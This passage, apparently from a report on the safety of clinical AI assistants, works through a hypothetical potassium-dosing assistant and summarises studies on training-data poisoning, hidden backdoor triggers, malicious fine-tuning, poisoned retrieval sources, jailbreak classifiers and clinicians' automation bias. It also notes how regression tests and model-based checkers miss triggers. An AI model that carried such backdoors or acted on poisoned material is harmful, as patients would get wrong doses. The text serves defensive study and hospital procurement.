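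Output checks examine what the model has written before anyone uses it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the data in the prompt. This helps against invented numbers, but an attacker's number may already be in the prompt. A check on the potassium assistant should therefore compare the dose with the protocol and the laboratory record. A doctor reviewing the output may also notice the problem.

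To defend against jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the type of disguise and add a reminder to the prompt. It identified the type correctly about 98 per cent of the time in validation. Safety scores improved substantially for weaker models but only slightly for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The classifier learned from the same three families of disguise used in the test, so it might miss a new one.

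### A false allergy entry

Suppose a patient's potassium is 2.7 mmol/L, low enough to need prompt treatment, but his allergy list falsely says that potassium chloride tablets once made his throat swell. A nurse may have typed the entry into the wrong record, or somebody may have added it to keep the patient from being treated. The words are the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from the text which happened.

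An injection filter would miss the entry because it contains no instruction. Sakib and colleagues' defence would probably miss it too. A reported reaction looks like a finding, so the software would use it as evidence instead of checking it.

Making the assistant more likely to reject what it reads could be dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 allergy entries are false, and the assistant rejects 90 per cent of the false entries and 20 per cent of the true ones. It would catch 18 false allergies but dismiss 196 real ones. It would still score well on a test that plants only false details, because the test would not measure how often it rejects true ones. Testers therefore also need true entries in the same wording. Sakib and colleagues include true notes in their tests for a similar reason.

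Whether the allergy entry was a mistake or an attack, the assistant should immediately alert a doctor to both the low result and the recorded allergy. It should not order the tablets, quietly withhold treatment or delete the entry. It can also tell the doctor who made the entry and when, and whether the patient has since taken the same tablets without a reaction. The doctor can then question the patient and, if necessary, choose another treatment.

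Once the patient is safe, the hospital's next steps depend on how the false allergy entry was made. If a nurse had two records open and entered the allergy in the wrong one, the hospital might make the patient's name clearer on the screen. If one account added the same allergy to 30 patients within an hour, the hospital should suspend the account and check every record it changed. A faulty data import could also produce that pattern, so the hospital should first log the incident as a false entry and call it an attack only if the investigation supports that.

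## Attacks on training data and reference sources

An attacker can also corrupt the material a system relies on before anyone uses the system. A false dose in the hospital's potassium protocol would mislead the potassium assistant about every patient, whereas a false line in one patient's notes can mislead it only about that patient. If ten wards each had 20 low results a week, the assistant would place about 200 wrong orders a week, even though the laboratory results and notes were genuine. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because the system still answers correctly on everything the attacker left alone.

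| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | The text that developers train a model on | Web pages with false advice about potassium enter the training data |
| Malicious fine-tuning | A finished model, through further training on harmful examples | A hospital downloads a medical model that somebody has trained to recommend excessive doses |
| Reference poisoning | The documents a system looks up | Somebody changes the dose in the protocol |

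The first two attacks can also install a backdoor, a hidden trigger word or phrase that makes the model misbehave. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Reference documents can also contain prompt injections, but false content alone can be enough to mislead the model.

### False claims in training data

In the best-known medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the team's own medical centre, identifies the dataset as the Pile and reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly raised the risk of harm. One false claim the team explored came from an invented study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

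*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that poisoning raised harmful answers by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The harmful answers were responses to adversarial prompts, so the increase doesn't measure how often a hospital's patients would get bad advice. A benchmark could miss such an attack because, if poisoning makes one correct answer wrong on a 1,273-question licensing exam, the score falls by only 0.08 percentage points.

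An attacker who can modify the model itself does not need to tamper with its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

### Malicious fine-tuning

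In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes and tested them on 200 others. They trained one copy of each model on normal answers and another on harmful ones, which discouraged COVID-19 vaccination or recommended a dangerous drug combination or unnecessary tests.

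| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3-70B, normal | Llama-3.3-70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| The drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The study's 2024 preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, found similar effects in GPT-4 and Llama 2. The journal version added GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, and neither was more resistant than its predecessor. All of these models are now old, but customers can still fine-tune newer ones, and a model that learns well from fine-tuning will probably also learn well from bad examples.

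Across three attacks and three medical exams, the poisoned copy of GPT-4o scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the normal copy. The team describes the effect as negligible, but the largest drop, from 67.7 to 61.2 per cent on questions about medical research, is hard to attribute to chance. A hospital would probably still miss the drop, because it would have no clean copy to compare scores with.

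### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Developers train larger models on more text, so larger models would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a hidden trigger.

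The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If the attack had required the same share at every size, it would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

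This seems to conflict with the medical fine-tuning study, which found that harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share grew and that the attack needed a substantial number of poisoned samples. But that study's training set was limited in size, so the number and the share rose together. The attacks also differed, because clean text almost never contains a hidden trigger and so doesn't contradict what the poisoned documents teach, while a false claim about vaccines is contradicted by every true statement about vaccines in the same data. A fixed number of poisoned documents may therefore be enough to plant hidden triggers but not ordinary medical falsehoods, though none of these studies tested that directly.

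Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their triggers would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. A second trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The experiments show that large models are easier to poison than many researchers assumed, but they do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a finished medical product.

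### Poisoned reference collections

An attacker can poison a reference collection without access to the model or its training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers to health questions matched the medical evidence when each question came with one document. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with neutrally worded questions.

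| Document supplied | Right on general health | Right on COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page written by a person | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Page generated to support the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The harmful pages in the third row were ordinary web misinformation, yet they roughly halved GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions. The model resisted false claims about COVID-19 much better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more effort into training models on that subject. If so, a model that resists well-known misinformation may still accept obscure false claims. The two sets contained only 27 and 22 questions. Giving the model a single harmful document is also close to the worst case, and the team found that accuracy could hold up when helpful documents were present too.

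Telling the model to distrust its documents is not a good solution, because it often needs them. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) tested this trade-off by attaching synthetic false passages to exam questions. Accuracy fell from 85.7 to 33.3 per cent when models simply accepted the passages. The paper also compared several ways of using the material, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column of the table covers harder questions that came with a false chain of reasoning.

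| Method | False passages | Sound passages from research papers | False reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the material | 86.4% | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| Use the material | 54.7% | 69.7% | 21.6% |
| Astute RAG, which reconciles it with the model's own knowledge | 91.1% | 54.8% | 64.9% |
| InstructRAG, an earlier method | 91.1% | 72.2% | 54.6% |
| Med-TrustRouter, the team's method | 88.1% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

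Med-TrustRouter produces five candidate answers and keeps the model's direct answer unless another looks reliably better or a second model rates the passage as trustworthy. It had the best worst-case score, but InstructRAG scored higher in the first two columns. Judging by the percentages, the last column covers only 97 questions, so the router's lead there amounts to 16 answers. It also needs nearly six model calls per question, and across the poisoned tests it still overturned between 4 and 13 per cent of the correct direct answers.

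Collections of medical images are also vulnerable to poisoning. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning less than 1 per cent of the entries led five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to give plausible but wrong answers.

### What the defences catch and miss

A hospital can record who issued each reference document and when, and store a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anybody alters it. This exposes a forged protocol or one edited after approval, but not a mistake by the genuine issuer. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the origin of retrieved content, but none of the experiments above measured how many attacks this would stop.

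Tracing a model's training data is much harder. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage, since the attacker must plant the documents first and the developer can inspect them later. A hospital that rents its model can't inspect the training data and has to rely on the supplier.

Software can also check the system's answers against a curated knowledge base. Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items such as a drug and the diseases it treats. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, which together imply that about 80 per cent of its warnings were correct. That share would fall if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test answers were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the sound ones. At these rates, on a ward where 10 answers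 in 1,000 are harmful, it would catch about nine and raise more than 220 false alarms.

A knowledge base can confirm that a drug treats a disease, but it may not contain the right dose for a patient with failing kidneys. An attacker could also poison the knowledge base itself. Checking with another language model gives mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used a model to judge passages, and it recognised over 92 per cent of the poisoned ones, but they warn that it might miss a new kind of attack. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones in the fine-tuning study, its accuracy was below 1 per cent. Random guessing would have been far more accurate, so GPT-4 presumably accepted nearly everything as clean.

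In the fine-tuning study, the poisoned copies of Llama-3.3 had larger values among their newly trained parameters than clean copies did, but only someone with a clean copy could make this comparison. Rewording the input reduced the attack's success against fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of 43 per cent. When the attacker had included reworded prompts in the training, the reduction was only 10 per cent, and for Llama-3.3 the benefit disappeared.

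A hospital without access to the parameters can still compare the old and new models with its regression test. The comparison should reveal a model that now discourages every vaccination. It will probably miss a hidden trigger, because the test cases are unlikely to contain it. If the trigger occurs in one real case in 10,000, a random sample of 500 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of including it. The comparison also shows no difference if both versions learned from the same poisoned data.

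Restricting who can edit sources prevents some attacks. If a pharmacist and a doctor must both approve any change to the potassium protocol, neither a visitor at an unlocked terminal nor one dishonest employee can alter the dose. The restriction gives no protection if the hospital automatically copies its guidelines from an outside website that an attacker controls. It also slows urgent corrections.

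### A guideline withdrawn after indexing

Suppose the hospital adds a potassium guideline to its index in January, when the recommended dose is 40 millimoles. In June, the issuing body withdraws the guideline because that dose has proved too high for older patients. The index still contains the January text, so the assistant keeps ordering 40 millimoles. An attacker who changed a correct dose from 20 millimoles to 40 would do the same damage.

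This document would pass most of the defences. It came from the genuine issuer, its checksum matches, only authorised staff have handled it, and today's copy is identical to January's. A knowledge base would flag the dose only if somebody had updated it since June. The pharmacist may not object either, having used the same dose for years.

Zhang and colleagues include outdated guidelines among their attacks, but a language model wrote those passages to support a particular wrong answer. A real withdrawn guideline was written by experts and was correct at the time, so a checker may find nothing wrong in its text. The checker would need the withdrawal notice, which is in another document.

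The hospital therefore needs to check regularly with each issuer that its guidelines are still in force. With monthly checks, a withdrawal would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, and the ten wards would process about 430 low results in that time. Daily checks would reduce that average to about 14 results. If the issuer can't confirm a guideline's status, the assistant should refer the dose to a doctor. An age limit would be simpler, but it would discard old guidelines that are still correct and keep new ones that the issuer has already withdrawn.

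Withdrawal notices need the same checks of origin as guidelines, since an attacker could use a false notice to remove correct advice. Deleting a withdrawn guideline doesn't change a model already fine-tuned on it or help patients who have already received a dose based on it. The log of each order's configuration should therefore include the guideline version, so that staff can find those patients.

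## People as a safeguard against wrong answers

Many of the defences described so far hand the decision to a person. The potassium assistant calls a doctor when a record is incomplete, and a pharmacist may look at its orders before the drug reaches the patient. The usual argument for relying on these people has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system sometimes gives a wrong answer.
2. A person reviews every answer before it takes effect.
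3. The person notices the wrong answers.
4. The person corrects them.
5. The system and the person together are therefore reliable.

How well people guard against an AI assistant's errors depends on how often they review its output, notice the errors and correct them. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 90 per cent of the assistant's potassium orders, notices 70 per cent of the errors in those orders, and corrects 95 per cent of the errors they notice. The pharmacist then stops 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent, of all errors. If the assistant gets 5 per cent of its orders wrong, about 2 per cent of all orders are still wrong when they reach a patient. A hospital with 50,000 potassium orders a year would carry out about 1,000 wrong ones.

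Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the pharmacist wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct orders, the final error rate rises from 2 per cent to nearly 3 per cent.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports that physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians left some drafts unedited. They may not have read those drafts, or may have read them and missed the errors, but the patient would receive the same mistake either way.

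One reason for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice because a machine gave it, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

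| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product in the study was fictitious, and users would probably stop trusting a real one that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans. The drop in accuracy also overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it is measured against accuracy with right advice instead of with no advice.

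Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half received the model's advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

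| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect because they include the three unaltered cases as well as the three altered ones. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the physicians who were offered wrong advice would have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the altered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

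Physicians in the trial often failed to replace a wrong answer with a right one. We can't tell whether they would have done better without the model, because the trial had no group that worked without advice.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that physicians made harmful decisions far more often when an AI system gave them deliberately harmful advice, and that clinical experience did not clearly protect them.

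### Members of the public using a model

When somebody asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, the only person checking the answer has no medical training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before they collected the data.

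Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

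| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

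The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' responses named one, about 47 per cent of the control group's responses would have done so.

Participants often left out facts that the models needed. Of the 30 conversations the team read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7 per cent correct, so participants had filtered out few of the wrong suggestions.

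Some errors were impossible to notice from a single conversation. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, and neither saw the other's answer.

The set-up partly explains the difference between the models' scores and the participants'. When tested alone, the models received the whole scenario, and an answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. The control group is a fairer comparison because its members were also people working from a scenario.

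The models' exam scores would not have predicted these results. The models answered 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. They scored higher than their users had in the trial on level of care in 26 of 30 comparisons, and on naming a condition in all 30. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent in the trial. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did on each scenario.

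Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Their scores only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would choose the right level of care, and did not predict which conditions real people would name. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

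The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but a high exam score can't show whether they are. A developer has to test a chatbot with people to find out whether the public will do better with it than with a search engine.

### When the missed errors are the plausible ones

A catch rate of 60 per cent is an average over different kinds of error. A pharmacist will probably stop an order for 400 millimoles of potassium, but is less likely to question an ordinary 20-millimole dose for a patient whose kidney disease appears only in an old note.

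Suppose the assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 orders, 30 of them obvious and 20 plausible. The pharmacist catches 90 per cent of the obvious errors but only 15 per cent of the plausible ones. The supplier then updates the model, removing 20 of the obvious errors.

| Per 1,000 orders | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: made | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Caught | 27 | 3 | 30 |
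| Reach patients | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| After the update: made | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Caught | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Reach patients | 1 | 17 | 18 |

Before the update, the pharmacist catches 60 per cent of errors and 20 in every 1,000 orders reach patients with an error, as in the first example. After it, a hospital that still assumed a 60 per cent catch rate would expect 12 errors per 1,000 orders to reach patients, but 18 do. The number reaching patients falls by only 10 per cent, although the assistant makes 40 per cent fewer errors.

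The catch rates in this example are invented, and none of the trials above compared obvious errors with plausible ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but untested that fluent language makes automation bias worse. Pharmacists might also become less watchful as the assistant improves. The experiments planted errors in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, but if the assistant is wrong in only 3 per cent, a pharmacist who approves everything will be right 97 times in 100.

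### Models that check clinicians

Some of the best evidence for combining people and models comes from having the model check the clinician, rather than the reverse. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and warn them about possible mistakes. They compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Slightly fewer of their patients said they were not feeling better (3.8 against 4.3 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics, or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

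*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of these clinicians' patients and 2.0 per cent of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the tool was estimated to reduce treatment failure, but the result was still compatible with no effect.

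The trial also shows that people can weaken a system by rejecting good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 91.8 per cent safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent of the warnings fully and 57.3 per cent partly. The experts considered 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' responses unjustified. These figures imply that clinicians wrongly ignored some or all of a sound warning in at least 439 cases.

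Reviewers in both Kenyan studies worked from records, so the improvement in ratings may partly reflect better notes rather than better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a model and revised the plan. A physician on site then examined the patient and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

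The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for three common conditions did not show better detection either. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

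### Designs that make checking easier

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda redesigned it to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal, but they had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

People who see too many warnings learn to dismiss them. In early tests, the tool showed a red warning whenever parts of a patient's history were missing, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red warning for missing vital signs such as temperature. Penda also made the tool check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished it, because advice that arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient was awkward to act on.

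During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or only to write notes that did not trigger a red signal.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a design meant to expose wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on past tests and, for each case, a score and a coloured light based on ratings by three other models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

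This is encouraging, but the trial can't show which part of the design helped. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. If several models make the same mistake in practice, the light could be green for a wrong answer. Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score.

For the potassium assistant, the order screen could show the latest potassium result, when the laboratory took it, and the patient's kidney function, copied directly from the record. The pharmacist could then check the dose against these values instead of the assistant's explanation. If kidney function is missing, the screen should show that it is missing. The pharmacist could also choose a dose before seeing the assistant's, which might reduce automation bias but would use up much of the time the assistant was supposed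 to save.

### Comparison with care without AI

Defenders of medical AI can reply that clinicians also make mistakes without it, so a hospital should compare assisted care with ordinary care instead of with perfection. Judging by figures published by Korom and colleagues, clinicians without the AI Consult tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits reviewed, and treatment errors in just over half. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinician who credits the tool with helping her recognise the illness of a child who would otherwise have "just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

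The comparison is appropriate, but its result depends on the task. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people without a language model were better at naming relevant conditions than people with one. The Kenyan results don't show that a pharmacist would catch the potassium assistant's errors, because in Kenya the clinician decided first and the model then checked the decision.

The ward's doctors might get 3 per cent of potassium orders wrong by themselves and 2 per cent wrong with the assistant and the pharmacist. The errors could still do more harm in the second case if more of them were overdoses.

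## Writing reliability requirements for medical systems

A hospital that buys an AI assistant has to write its requirements into the contract. "The system shall be robust" is a poor requirement because no test result would clearly violate it. If the assistant orders a duplicate dose after losing its connection, the supplier can still call it robust because it handled reworded notes well. With a testable requirement, the hospital and supplier agree before the test which results would count as a failure.

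A reliability requirement has seven parts: the task, the patients and conditions it covers, what counts as a failure, how severe each failure is, the highest acceptable failure rate, the required response to a fault, and the evidence the supplier must provide.

### A requirement for the potassium assistant

All the numbers in this table and the next are illustrative. A hospital would have to set its own with its doctors and pharmacists.

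| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | For each new potassium result, order the dose in the current protocol, order nothing, or call a doctor, as the protocol requires |
| Patients and conditions | Adults on the ten general wards, with records of any length, at quiet and busy hours. Results from dialysis patients go straight to a doctor |
| Failure | Any order that differs from the protocol in patient, drug, dose, route or time; a low result with no order or call within 30 minutes; an unnecessary call to a doctor |
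| Severity | Severe: more potassium than the protocol allows, or no response to a result below 2.5. Minor: an unnecessary call. Moderate: everything else |
| Highest acceptable rate | Severe: 1 in 10,000 results. Moderate: 1 in 1,000. Minor: 1 in 20. The same limits apply separately to patients with kidney disease. Testers count failures before the pharmacist's check |
| Response to a fault | If the result, the kidney function or the protocol is missing, order nothing and tell the nurse within 10 minutes |
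| Evidence | A test of the exact configuration that will go live, on the hospital's own past cases, which the supplier has not seen. Pharmacists agree the right answers first. The supplier repeats the test after every change |

At 50,000 results a year, these limits allow five severe failures, 50 moderate ones and 2,500 unnecessary calls. Staff may find these counts easier to judge than the rates. The limit on unnecessary calls rules out an assistant that avoids every overdose by referring every patient to a doctor.

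Patients with kidney disease need their own limit because the overall failure rate can hide a higher rate among them. A system with five severe failures in 50,000 results meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. But if these patients account for a tenth of the results and all five failures, their rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

Whether the assistant passes also depends on the point at which testers count failures. If they counted only the errors left after the pharmacist's check, and the pharmacist stopped 60 per cent, the assistant could make two and a half times as many errors and still pass.

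### Clauses for repeatability, lost connections and tampering

The main requirement covers ordinary work. Three further clauses keep the same task and patients but test different conditions.

| Part | Repeatability | Lost connection | Tampered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The same record, run ten times at quiet and busy hours | Any connection fails for between one second and four hours. Some confirmations get lost and some orders arrive late | Somebody adds false text to the notes or allergy list but can't change laboratory results, the protocol or the assistant's instructions |
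| Failure | Two runs differ in patient, drug, dose, route or time, or only one places an order | An order based on an old result, a duplicate order, or a low result that nobody hears about | More potassium than the protocol allows, or treatment withheld without alerting a doctor |
| Severity | Severe if either run orders too much potassium, otherwise moderate | Severe for a wrong or duplicate order, otherwise moderate | Severe |
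| Highest acceptable rate | 2 in 1,000 pairs of runs, none of them severe | Severe: 1 in 1,000 faults. Moderate: 1 in 100 | No success by two testers in ten working days |
| Response | Only draft orders for a doctor to sign until engineers find the cause | Use one order number for every attempt, stop after two minutes, and show the nurse any unresolved order. Separate software warns her if the assistant is down | Order nothing, show a doctor the result and the suspect entry, and log both |
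| Evidence | 500 past records in the live configuration | Fault injection in a copy of the hospital's systems, including complete but wrong replies | A report by independent testers, who may reword their text after each attempt and who also test true entries |

The repeatability limit follows from the main requirement. An assistant that failed at random on 1 result in 1,000 would give different orders in about 2 pairs of runs in 1,000 (2 × 0.001 × 0.999). The limit is still useful because a computer can compare two orders without a pharmacist judging which one is right, so the hospital can test many more records than its pharmacists could mark.

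The tampering clause limits what testers may achieve in a stated time instead of setting a rate, because attackers choose whatever wording works. The ten-day period reflects a judgement about how hard a real attacker would try, and a hospital could reasonably choose a longer one.

### What the EU's Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI whose strictest technical rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Suggested means include backups and fail-safe plans. Manufacturers must also take measures, where appropriate, to deal with attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned model components or inputs designed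 to cause mistakes.

Article 15 names some kinds of failure and some responses, but it sets no severity scale or maximum failure rate. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Other articles fill part of the gap. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they choose beforehand, and Article 13 requires them to tell users what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested.

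The rules also treat accidents and attacks separately, which could leave a gap. A nurse's mistaken allergy entry falls under the rule on faults, while the rule on attacks covers "unauthorised third parties". An employee who deliberately enters a false allergy using a genuine login may not fit that description. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say other scholars have largely neglected.

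A vague duty can easily become a check on paperwork. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests yes-or-no checks, including whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A report that showed a duplicate dose after every timeout would satisfy that check.

### When it applies to medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices fall under these rules. The rules apply only if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, so some of the lowest-risk devices are exempt.

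Article 15 will apply alongside the EU's medical-device regulations, but manufacturers will go through one assessment for both, using the procedure in device law. Organisations called notified bodies carry out most of these assessments. Their association, Team-NB, says that removing medical devices from the Act's direct scope would not have changed what developers must do, because legislators would have moved the same requirements into device law.

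The exact requirements for 2028 are still undecided. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit how parts of Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

An assistant already in use before August 2028 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers and regulators could easily disagree about whether a new model under the same name counts as a significant change. Since an update can break cases that used to work, a hospital should repeat its tests after every update, whether or not the change is legally significant.

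### What US regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has no single rule equivalent to Article 15. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should document when they apply to sell a device with AI software. The document was still a draft in July 2026.

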